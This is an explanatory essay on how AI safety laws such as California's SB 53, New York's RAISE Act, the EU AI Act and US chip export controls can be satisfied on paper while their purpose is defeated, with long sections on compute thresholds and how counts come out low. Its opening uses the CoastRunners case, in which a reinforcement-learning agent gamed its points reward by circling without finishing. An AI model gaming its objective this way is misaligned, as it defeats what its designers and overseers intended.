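# Writing AI safety rules that survive letter-of-the-law compliance

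## How a company can obey a safety rule and defeat its purpose

Every safety rule has a purpose, such as keeping an AI model from causing a disaster, and a text that approximates that purpose in words and numbers. Letter-of-the-law compliance means satisfying the text while defeating the purpose. The problem is much older than AI, but it matters for AI now because governments have begun to write rules for frontier developers, and these companies have commercial reasons to read the rules closely. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. AI researchers study a related problem, called specification gaming, in which an AI model scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designer wanted.

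In the best-known example, from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. A player wins the game by finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the researchers rewarded points because that was easier than rewarding placement. They assumed that an agent trained to score points would complete the course. The agent instead drove in tight circles without ever finishing, collecting the same power-ups repeatedly while crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire. It scored far more this way than it could have by racing. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, begins with this episode and applies AI researchers' vocabulary for such failures to law.

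### From reward functions to statutes

That vocabulary separates three levels. The ideal specification is a hypothetical one that would produce a system that does exactly what its creators want, which for the boat was "win the race". The design specification is the one the builders use, here "collect as many points as possible". The revealed specification is the one that best describes what the finished system does, which here was to circle and crash without finishing the race. Researchers call it misspecification when the revealed specification differs from the ideal one.

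A law's purpose corresponds to the ideal specification, and its text to the design specification. The revealed specification is the effect the text has once officials and courts have interpreted and enforced it. On this account, a law is misspecified when it relies on stand-in terms or numbers and its effects fail to serve its purpose.

A law can go wrong in two places, and one is the step from purpose to text. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons "in orbit around the Earth". The Soviet Union then built a system that sent missiles onto an orbital path and brought them down on their targets before they completed a circuit. An object is not in orbit until it has gone around once, so the system did not breach the treaty, even though it could strike from space and evade American early-warning radar. In 1979 the Soviets agreed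 to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

Enforcement can also move a rule further from its purpose or closer to it. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to check social media at work against an employer's policy. Courts eventually adopted narrower readings, which brought the law in practice closer to what its drafters wanted than the law on paper. By then, prosecutors had charged several people under the broad reading.

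### Proxies, and rules that catch too much or too little

A proxy is a measurable term or number in a rule that stands in for what the rule-maker cares about. Theorists still use the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's example of a rule against vehicles in a public park. An automobile is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, toy cars and airplanes fall in what Hart called the word's penumbra, where its meaning is debatable. Vagueness is a different problem from a badly chosen proxy, which one can detect only by asking what the rule is for. If the park authority only wants to keep visitors from breathing diesel fumes, the rule is overinclusive, because it also bans vehicles that emit none. If the authority only wants to prevent loud music, the rule is underinclusive, because anyone can carry a speaker in by hand.

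Those two terms come from another legal philosopher, Frederick Schauer, who did not take them as an argument against proxies. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving. But drivers can follow it, and police can enforce it, far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. In many cases the gain in simplicity is worth the errors.

A driver can obey the speed limit and still be dangerous in thick fog, but drivers can do little to exploit this gap between the rule and its purpose. A technology company can do more, because it can redesign its product. For example, in October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licenses for exports of advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply, and sold the modified versions in China as the A800 and H800. A proxy that fitted well when officials chose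 it can therefore fit badly soon afterwards, because their choice gives companies a reason to design around it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

A rule can also fail without anyone trying to evade it, because technology changes. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act, which allowed people to copy music at home and added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. Congress expected digital audio tape recorders to become common in homes, and the Act's definition of a "digital musical recording" left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When mp3 players appeared, the recording industry's trade association sued the makers of one, the Rio, and lost because the Rio took its files from a hard drive and so did not copy "digital musical recordings" as the Act defined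 them. The federal appeals court conceded that its reading would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could avoid the Act by passing the music through a computer.

Nevada's legislature made the opposite mistake in 2011. It meant to regulate driverless cars, but its definition also covered cars with automatic collision avoidance and other driver aids already common in new models. It had to repeal the law and replace it with one that had a more detailed definition.

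An underinclusive safety rule leaves a gap that a company can use. An overinclusive one creates opponents, including people whose conduct worries nobody, and they press for exemptions and narrower wording that the next company will search for gaps. The word "frontier" in AI laws can lead to both errors. It is a proxy for something like "models capable enough to pose severe risks to public safety", and a legislature has to define it using further proxies.

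### Violation, avoidance and honest misreading

A company may fail to serve a rule's purpose because it broke the rule, got around it or misunderstood it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that causes death or injury (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a public database of AI policy). A developer that discovers such an incident and never reports it breaks the law, and the familiar remedy is to detect the violation and penalize it.

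In avoidance, a company follows the text of a rule but arranges its affairs so that the rule's purpose fails, as Nvidia did when it redesigned its chips to fit the US export rule. Its A800 chip complied with the rule as written, so the Commerce Department had nothing to punish. A regulator can respond by rewriting the text or by relying on an anti-avoidance clause, which lets a court or regulator disregard arrangements that a company makes mainly to escape a rule.

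In an honest misreading, the company tries to follow the rule but adopts an interpretation that officials later reject. Some misreadings are inevitable because rules have what Hart called a penumbra, the borderline cases where the wording doesn't settle whether the rule applies. Clearer guidance does more to prevent these misreadings than heavier fines.

The three can be hard to tell apart from outside because they differ mostly in what the company knew and intended. Some laws take this difference into account. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models that infringe it "intentionally or negligently" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).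 When critics allege a breach, the company will usually defend its conduct as a reasonable reading of the rule, and the breach remains an allegation until a court or regulator decides.

### Why paper compliance can be the cheapest choice

Letter-of-the-law compliance is a form of avoidance, and a small model shows why a company might drift into it without any special malice. Suppose a developer can ignore a rule, comply on paper, or make its AI model safer in fact, and suppose that a developer that does the real safety work satisfies the paperwork as well. Let *s* be the yearly cost of real safety and *c* the cost of paper compliance. *F* is the fine and *p* the chance that a company that ignores the rule has to pay it. A serious accident happens with probability *q* in a given year, or with the lower probability *r* if the company has done the real work. *L* is the part of the accident's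 cost that lands on the company itself, through lawsuits or lost business. The expected costs to the company are then:

```
ignore the rule:        p × F  +  q × L
comply on paper:        c      +  q × L
make the model safer:   s      +  r × L
```

The fine appears only in the top line because it depends on the proxy, not the harm, and a company that complies on paper has met the proxy. A bigger fine can push companies out of the top line, but it can't move them from the middle line to the bottom one. They make that move only if the accident losses they avoid, (*q* − *r*) × *L*, exceed the extra cost of real safety, *s* − *c*.

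In a hypothetical example, real safety work costs a company $40 million a year and paperwork costs $2 million. The fine for ignoring the rule is $10 million, and a company that ignores it has an even chance of being fined. An accident would cost the world $10 billion, of which the company would bear $2 billion, and real safety work cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. The company's expected yearly cost is then $25 million if it ignores the rule ($5 million in fines and $20 million in accident losses), $22 million if it complies only on paper, and $44 million if it does the real safety work. The company chooses paper compliance, and would do so even if the legislature multiplied the fine by ten, because a larger fine raises only the cost of ignoring the rule.

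The fine only moves money from the company to the state, so it isn't a loss to society as a whole. Leaving it out, real safety costs society $60 million a year, ignoring the rule costs $100 million, and paper compliance costs $102 million. The company has chosen the worst of the three for society, since paper compliance adds $2 million of paperwork to the losses from ignoring the rule.

In this example, real safety would become the cheaper option if the company had to bear more than $4.75 billion of the accident's cost, a little under half. It would also become cheaper if auditors or courts looked beyond the documents and the expected fine for hollow compliance exceeded the $22 million difference between the two options. A $100 million fine would require a chance of exposure above 22 percent, and a $10 million fine would be too small even if exposure were certain. California caps its fine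 at $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it.

The model is crude, and it is unfair to disclosure laws in one respect. The California legislature declared that SB 53 is meant to "create more transparency", so a company that publishes accurate information only because it has to still serves part of the law's purpose. In the model, real safety work also always satisfies the proxy. In practice, if a rule fits badly enough, a careful company may have to pay for both safety work and separate compliance work.

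### Where the comparison with AI models breaks down

The boat-racing agent had a reward signal but no access to the researchers' wish that it win, so it cheated only in a figurative sense. A company can look up the purpose of a safety rule, and California's statute opens with its purpose, in findings that list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among the feared outcomes. A company that defeats the purpose is therefore more blameworthy than the agent, and lawmakers can make a penalty depend on what the company knew.

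Companies also help shape the rules they must follow. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists how lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. The organized opposition came from business groups such as the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic, a frontier developer, supported the bill.

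New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through something similar. Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger guardrails. A later amendment cut the maximum fines by 90 percent, leaving $1 million for a first offense and $3 million for repeat offenses, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

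Industry influence does not always weaken a law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported Illinois's SB 315, the Daily Herald reported, and that law added the annual outside audits that California had dropped. But a company that has argued over a definition line by line knows exactly what the definition doesn't cover.

Reputation is another difference. A developer has to face customers, employees and legislators next year, which raises *L* in the model above. There is some evidence that this matters, since the major developers had published safety frameworks before any state law required it, as the California legislature acknowledged in its findings. The legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. This is roughly what one would expect if a developer's reputation depends on what outsiders can see. They can easily see whether a company has published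 a framework, but judging whether it is any good takes expertise and access.

Finally, a court can review conduct after the fact, whereas the boat agent's points were final once scored. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes". *The Governance Misspecification Problem* points out that such an explicit command binds even judges who would otherwise stick closely to the text, though there is little empirical evidence on how well these clauses work. In the Rio case, however, the judges saw that their reading would gut the statute and adopted it anyway, because they thought the wording was too plain to support the music industry's alternative readings.

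Regulators can also respond by changing the rule. The Commerce Department extended its export controls to the A800 and H800 chips in October 2023, a year after the original controls, and waived the usual 30-day wait so that the new rule took effect in less than a week. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, warned that if companies redesigned a chip around a new line, "I'm going to control it the very next day." An agency can do this only if its legislature has given it the power to change the rule. Under SB 53 as enacted, California's Department of Technology recommends new definitions once a year, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. An earlier version would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation who the law covers.

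### Four kinds of rule and a hybrid

Rules differ in where the proxy appears, so a company can exploit them in different ways. Schauer's road example shows the main types.

- A prescriptive rule sets out in advance what particular parties must do or must not do. The 55-mile-per-hour limit is one, and so is California's 15-day deadline for incident reports.
- An outcome standard fixes a result, measured by a test or by harm, and leaves the method open. A rule that every car must be able to stop within a certain distance works this way, as does a rule that drivers pay for the crashes they cause.
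- A burden-of-proof regime forbids an activity until the person who wants to carry it out has shown that it is safe enough. Nobody may drive alone before passing a driving test, and the equivalent for AI would be a ban on releasing a model until a regulator accepts the developer's evidence.
- A principles-based rule imposes a broad duty, such as taking reasonable care, and leaves its content to case-by-case judgment. "Drive safely" is an example, and so is the Sherman Antitrust Act's declaration that combinations in restraint of trade are illegal.

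For frontier AI, governments have favored self-written frameworks, which fit none of these cleanly. Under this arrangement, a company drafts its own safety policy, and a law or public pledge then commits it to following that policy. The frameworks are similar. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a study by the AI evaluation organization METR, companies name dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons, promise to test for them, and describe the security and safeguards they will apply when a model is close to having them.

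SB 53 is a hybrid of prescriptive rules and principles. It requires a company's framework to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and the use of models inside the company. Like a principle, it sets no standard that the approach must meet. But once the company has published its framework, it faces a fine for failing to comply with it, so the company has written prescriptive rules for itself. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this design, provided that government can check what companies report. They argue that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that the technology changes too fast for fixed requirements.

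The weak point of the choice model is that the company decides how hard it is to comply on paper. A developer can be penalized for breaking precise promises, but it can avoid that risk by making only general ones. It may also amend its promises, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies and their critics already disagree about how much this has happened.

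### The laws and commitments in question

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

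The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to show that they comply. The oldest of these instruments is a pledge that sixteen companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) describes the commitments as voluntary.

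| Instrument | Date | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a self-written framework; report on new models and on critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
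| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026; in force January 2027 | Same thresholds as California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; in force January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Same thresholds as California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
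| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties apply from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties where a model poses systemic risk | Document the model; for systemic risk, also assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Providers that choose to sign | Follow detailed commitments that put the Act's duties into practice | None of its own; the Act's fines apply |
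| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first; others joined later | Publish a framework with risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below them | None |

The three state laws share most of their wording, but some of the differences affect how far a company can comply through paperwork alone. California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" the ten subjects. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the yearly auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and disclosure requirements, not on whether its models are safe. In all three states, the main fines are for a missing or deficient document, a misleading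 statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the developer's own framework, and Illinois adds a missing audit. A large developer that runs a grave risk, describes it accurately and follows its own permissive framework owes no fine under any of those provisions.

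## Numerical thresholds that decide who is covered

Lawmakers who want a rule to cover only the riskiest products often set a numerical threshold. They choose a proxy for the danger, such as the speed of a chip or the amount of computation used to develop an AI model, specify how to measure it, and impose duties on anything above the threshold. Most companies can then quickly tell from their own figures that the rule doesn't apply to them.

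A company that wants to avoid the duties can choose a favorable way of counting, build a product that falls just under the threshold, or get the same capability from something that the chosen quantity doesn't measure. Officials can deal with a product just under the threshold by changing the threshold. That doesn't help once the quantity no longer tracks the danger, as happened with the US controls on supercomputers.

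### Supercomputers and AI chips

In the 1990s the US government wanted to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles and nuclear weapons. It restricted exports of "supercomputers", which it defined by speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The threshold was 195 MTOPS in 1991. Commercial machines made abroad soon reached that speed, so the controls cost American companies sales while doing less and less to stop other countries getting such computers. The Clinton administration raised the threshold to 1,500 in 1994, 7,000 in 1996 and 12,300 in 1999, and then three times in 2000, ending at 85,000. It had risen 436-fold in nine years, roughly doubling each year.

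Those increases kept up with faster computers but could not address clusters. By the late 1990s, engineers could link large numbers of ordinary computers, each below the limit, into a system that outperformed most supercomputers. This worked whatever the limit was, as long as the buyer could get enough computers. The MTOPS controls still stayed in force until 2006, when officials replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* estimates that the controls spent nearly seven years tied to a number that no longer had any significant relation to their purpose.

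The AI chip controls of October 2022 applied to a chip only if it both calculated fast and could transfer data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The transfer rate matters because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but transferred data at 400 gigabytes per second. It made the H800 by slowing the H100's connections in the same way. When the Commerce Department rewrote the rule a year later, it dropped the transfer rate as a condition, which brought both modified chips under the controls.

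Nvidia then made another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, according to Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. By 2026 the government was approving sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip that exceeds the limits. Few had arrived by July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the export-control bureau, spoke of a "very small quantity", as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. But The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who say Kessler pressed staff to approve the sales faster. A threshold like this one only determines which sales need a license, so how strict the control is depends on the officials who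 grant the licenses.

Some later gaps concerned who could buy or use the chips rather than chip specifications. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that sales of advanced chips need a license whenever the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, even if the buyer is a subsidiary in another country. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an 18-month enforcement gap that may have let Chinese firms buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses, though Trump administration officials dispute that there was a gap. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that couldn't legally buy a top Nvidia chip could still rent time on one in another country.

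The Commerce Department moved against renting on November 16, 2026, with a 132-page rule that it issued without prior notice or public comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule restricts chip exports to data centers in the more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the commerce secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate who directly or indirectly owns their customers. Four years after it began as a test of two chip specifications, the control had become a test of corporate ownership and data center location. The department has repaired its rule much faster than its predecessors did in the 1990s, but the repairs have made the rule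 considerably harder to follow.

### Counting the computation behind a model

Compute thresholds apply the same technique to AI models. Developers have generally made models more capable by training them with more computation, and they know roughly how much they will use before they begin. Regulators can therefore identify a model that deserves attention before anyone has tested it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) adds that outsiders can verify the figure, at least in principle.

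The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less if it judges the model's capabilities equivalent. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and has no provision for designating models below it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked, also used 10^26 for reporting. It set a much lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which could be dangerous at a fraction of the size.

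To estimate a training run, engineers usually multiply three numbers. One is the count of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and another is the count of tokens, the word fragments it trains on. The third is six. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training program works out how to correct it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens then comes to:

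```
6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations
```

This model is well over the European line but at only 36 percent of California's. It would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites an estimate that the computation used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. At that pace, the frontier crosses the tenfold gap between the two lines in about 20 months.

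Neither number is special. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and notes that no machine-learning research had found models above 10^26 operations especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the number as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept proxies in general but object to this one because its meaning changes so fast.

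A fixed computation threshold becomes less accurate over time for two reasons. Computation gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to cross the threshold, including ones that nobody worries about. Training methods also improve, so developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a basic model to classify images with 93 percent accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. The same threshold can therefore cover models that pose little danger while missing others that are dangerous, and moving it can't fix both problems. Erben and colleagues, whose work Ansari describes, recommended that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. This would exempt models that have become ordinary, but it would also exempt any that efficient training has made dangerous at 3 × 10^25. The Act allows the Commission to change the number but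 gives no formula for it.

### How the count can come out low

The formula with the factor of six describes a simple training run, in which a developer trains one model from scratch on a body of text. Few developers still work that way. Many use distillation, where they train a strong "teacher" model and then train a "student" model to imitate its output. Suppose the teacher took 9 × 10^25 operations and the student 2 × 10^25. If the developer must add the two together, the student is over California's threshold. If not, it is far below.

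Something similar has already happened with costs. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop directly. But V3 had learned much by distillation from a more powerful DeepSeek model, R1, and the figure excluded R1's cost. Casper and colleagues cite this as an example of how narrow accounting can produce a misleadingly low figure, but they do not say that DeepSeek was trying to escape a regulation.

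Synthetic data, which is text that one model generates to train another, poses a similar problem because generating it also takes computation. A recital in the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward the threshold. California's definition names the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue either way. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise several similar questions. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and someone has to decide whether the repeated part counts twice. A developer may also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to build a new model with less computation than the threshold.

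Reinforcement learning creates a different problem. Even when its computation is counted correctly, the total can mislead, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning can evidently add more capability than one spent on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and a threshold counts the two equally. Developers once spent about 99 percent of a model's training computation on pretraining. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Industry observers soon estimated that the later stages of training took 10 to 20 percent of the total, and many expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that o1 performed significantly better than other frontier models, especially in mathematics and coding. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding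 and math, and the bill almost certainly would not have covered it.

Models like o1 also do better when they have longer to think, and training counts don't include the computation this takes. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates this with a capability that would take 10^26 operations of training in a model that answers at once, but only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. The second model's training computation is a tenth of the European threshold. Ansari compares threshold regimes in the EU, the United States and Britain, and none of the three places any duty on computation at the time of use.

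According to Ansari's summary, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by Pistillo and Villalobos, identifies four of these escape routes: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model instead of starting again, and running a model with more computation than would normally be efficient. In the first three, the new developer benefits from training that was already done. A law can count that earlier computation too, as California's definition does by including the original training run along with later modifications. This doesn't work for the fourth route, because the extra computation happens when the model is used and there is no missing training to add.

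The EU handles inherited computation with a ratio. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. The Commission intends this test as an indication, not a strict rule. For the 3.6 × 10^25 model above, a third is 1.2 × 10^25. A company could therefore use 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify it, which is more than the EU's threshold for a model built from scratch, without becoming a provider under this test. It could also make a dangerous change with far less computation, since removing a model's safeguards or teaching it a specialized skill may take a tiny fraction of the computation used in the original training.

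### Seven principles for an honest count

Casper and colleagues propose accounting standards meant to make the count harder to manipulate without discouraging safety work. They set out seven principles:

1. Count everything the developer spends on developing the model, including teacher models, data preparation, and versions that it trained and then discarded.
2. Leave out open models and data that the developer obtained free from others, because tracing their cost is often impossible and anybody else could use them too. Regulators may still want to count material that the same developer released recently, for instance within the previous six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and begin its count from there.
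3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as filtering child sexual abuse material from the training data.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are out of reach, for example when a developer has paid to query another company's closed model.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate triggers for cost and for computation, so that crossing either one is enough. Data written by people is expensive but takes no computation, and data written by machines is cheap but takes a lot, so a developer could keep one total low by letting the other rise.
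7. Update the thresholds and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Casper and colleagues' first principle conflicts with 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a group set up by large AI companies. The forum recommended counting only end-to-end training and leaving out repeated computation and abandoned versions. Casper and colleagues argue that developers could use those exclusions to hide substantial parts of their work from regulators.

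Their own standards have weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. Basic research feeds into many models, and no one can say exactly how much of it belongs to each. The exemption for safety work gives developers an incentive to relabel ordinary improvements as safety, which is why the principles require a written justification. The six-month window is itself a numerical threshold, and a developer could wait seven months. The sixth principle also exposes a weakness in the American state laws. Their heaviest duties apply only to developers above both the computation and the revenue thresholds, so a company can avoid them by staying below either one. A well-funded laboratory that trains enormous models but sells very little would escape those duties.

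These thresholds work only if somebody can check the figures. According to Ansari's hardware paper, the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own reports and had no independent technical means of verifying them. The easiest source of evidence is the billing data that cloud companies already collect, such as how many chips a customer used and for how long, but this misses developers that own their data centers or spread the work over several providers. Software can also distinguish AI training from other work on a cluster. One set of classifiers did so with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested them against customers trying to disguise their work. Counters built into the chips would be harder to fool, but by one estimate that Ansari cites, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to deploy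 them widely enough.

### Whether developers have stayed under a line on purpose

Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers may have an incentive to keep models just below a compute threshold, but neither they nor Casper and colleagues name a company that has done so. The documented cases of products designed around a numerical threshold are Nvidia's chips.

Deliberate avoidance of a threshold would be hard to recognize. Distillation, efficient training and small reasoning models all save money, so developers have good reasons to use them even without a law. OpenAI's o1-mini would have escaped SB 1047, but nothing suggests that OpenAI made it small for that purpose. Without internal documents, an investigator who finds a model at 9 × 10^25 operations can't tell whether the developer was trying to avoid the law or save money.

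Developers also have little to gain at present from staying below the threshold. Nvidia stood to lose sales in one of the world's largest markets, but for a developer, the paperwork California requires above its threshold is a much smaller burden than giving up capability to stay below it. The lack of known cases may therefore be due more to light duties than to a well-chosen number. If a legislature attached a licensing requirement or a ban to 10^26 operations, developers would have much more reason to study the counting rules.

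### Covering the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather apply the rules to companies than to individual models. In their sample text, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The duties extend to everything risky the company does. Coverage doesn't depend on how much training a model took or how long it runs before answering, and no one has to decide when an updated model has become a new one.

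A test applied to companies also covers dangers that a test applied to models would miss. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies or to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also run hundreds of small models together as a single powerful system. The set of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do, so legislators would have to revise the threshold less often. Legislators also understand budgets better than training methods.

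The obvious way to avoid a spending threshold is to divide the spending among affiliates. A company planning to spend $1.2 billion could set up three that spend $400 million each, and none would reach the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this maneuver. Judges can disregard the separation between a company and its owners when the owners abuse it. Labor law treats firms that operate as one enterprise as a single employer, and banking regulators look at common control. They add that a sudden division into affiliates would be conspicuous because there are perhaps five to ten American companies at the frontier. California has already adopted part of this approach, since its $500 million revenue test combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates.

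The dispute over Chinese subsidiaries and Nvidia chips gives some reason to state such a test explicitly. Officials and the press disagreed about whether the rule had always covered foreign subsidiaries, even though the ownership question was simple. Common-control tests also don't cover partners that the developer doesn't control. A laboratory could buy a partly trained model or a large synthetic dataset from an independent supplier at a low price, in return for a share of later profits. Casper and colleagues address part of this problem by treating organizations in a formal partnership as a single developer, and a company-based law could borrow that definition.

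A bigger limitation is that a small company might build something dangerous. If methods improve until a modest budget is enough to build a model that can help design a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold will miss most of the companies that pose this risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. As an intermediate step, they suggest that a law could cover any company that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and regulate the company as a whole. The problems of counting operations would remain, but a developer would have to keep every one of its models below the threshold to avoid the law.

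### Perplexity as a shared limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring something else, namely how well a model predicts text. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress in prediction underlies most new abilities, and that developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards. The measure is called perplexity, and it is usually given as a logarithm. If *p₁* is the probability that the model assigned to the first token of a test passage before seeing it, *p₂* the probability for the second, and so on for *n* tokens, then:

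```
log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n
```

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a better predictor would score lower. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear at around 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's own scale. He proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. They would agree in advance on a concrete milestone for meeting that condition, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

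Perplexity has an advantage over a count of operations because it measures what the training achieved, so a more efficient method gives a developer no extra room within the limit. But a developer that reached a perplexity limit would have to stop, not just publish a document as it would under California's threshold, so it would have a much stronger incentive to keep the number on the permitted side of the limit.

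Timing would be difficult too. OpenAI published scores for 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) used these scores in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* to calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A model series would take around 11 months to pass through Pachocki's window at the earlier rate but less than seven weeks at the recent rate, leaving companies little time to negotiate what they must achieve before going further.

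The score also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, and Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that this lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the sum in the formula is 200 for both. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and scores 0.80, while the other divides it into 300 and scores 0.67. If the limit is 0.70, only the second has crossed it. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still need to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

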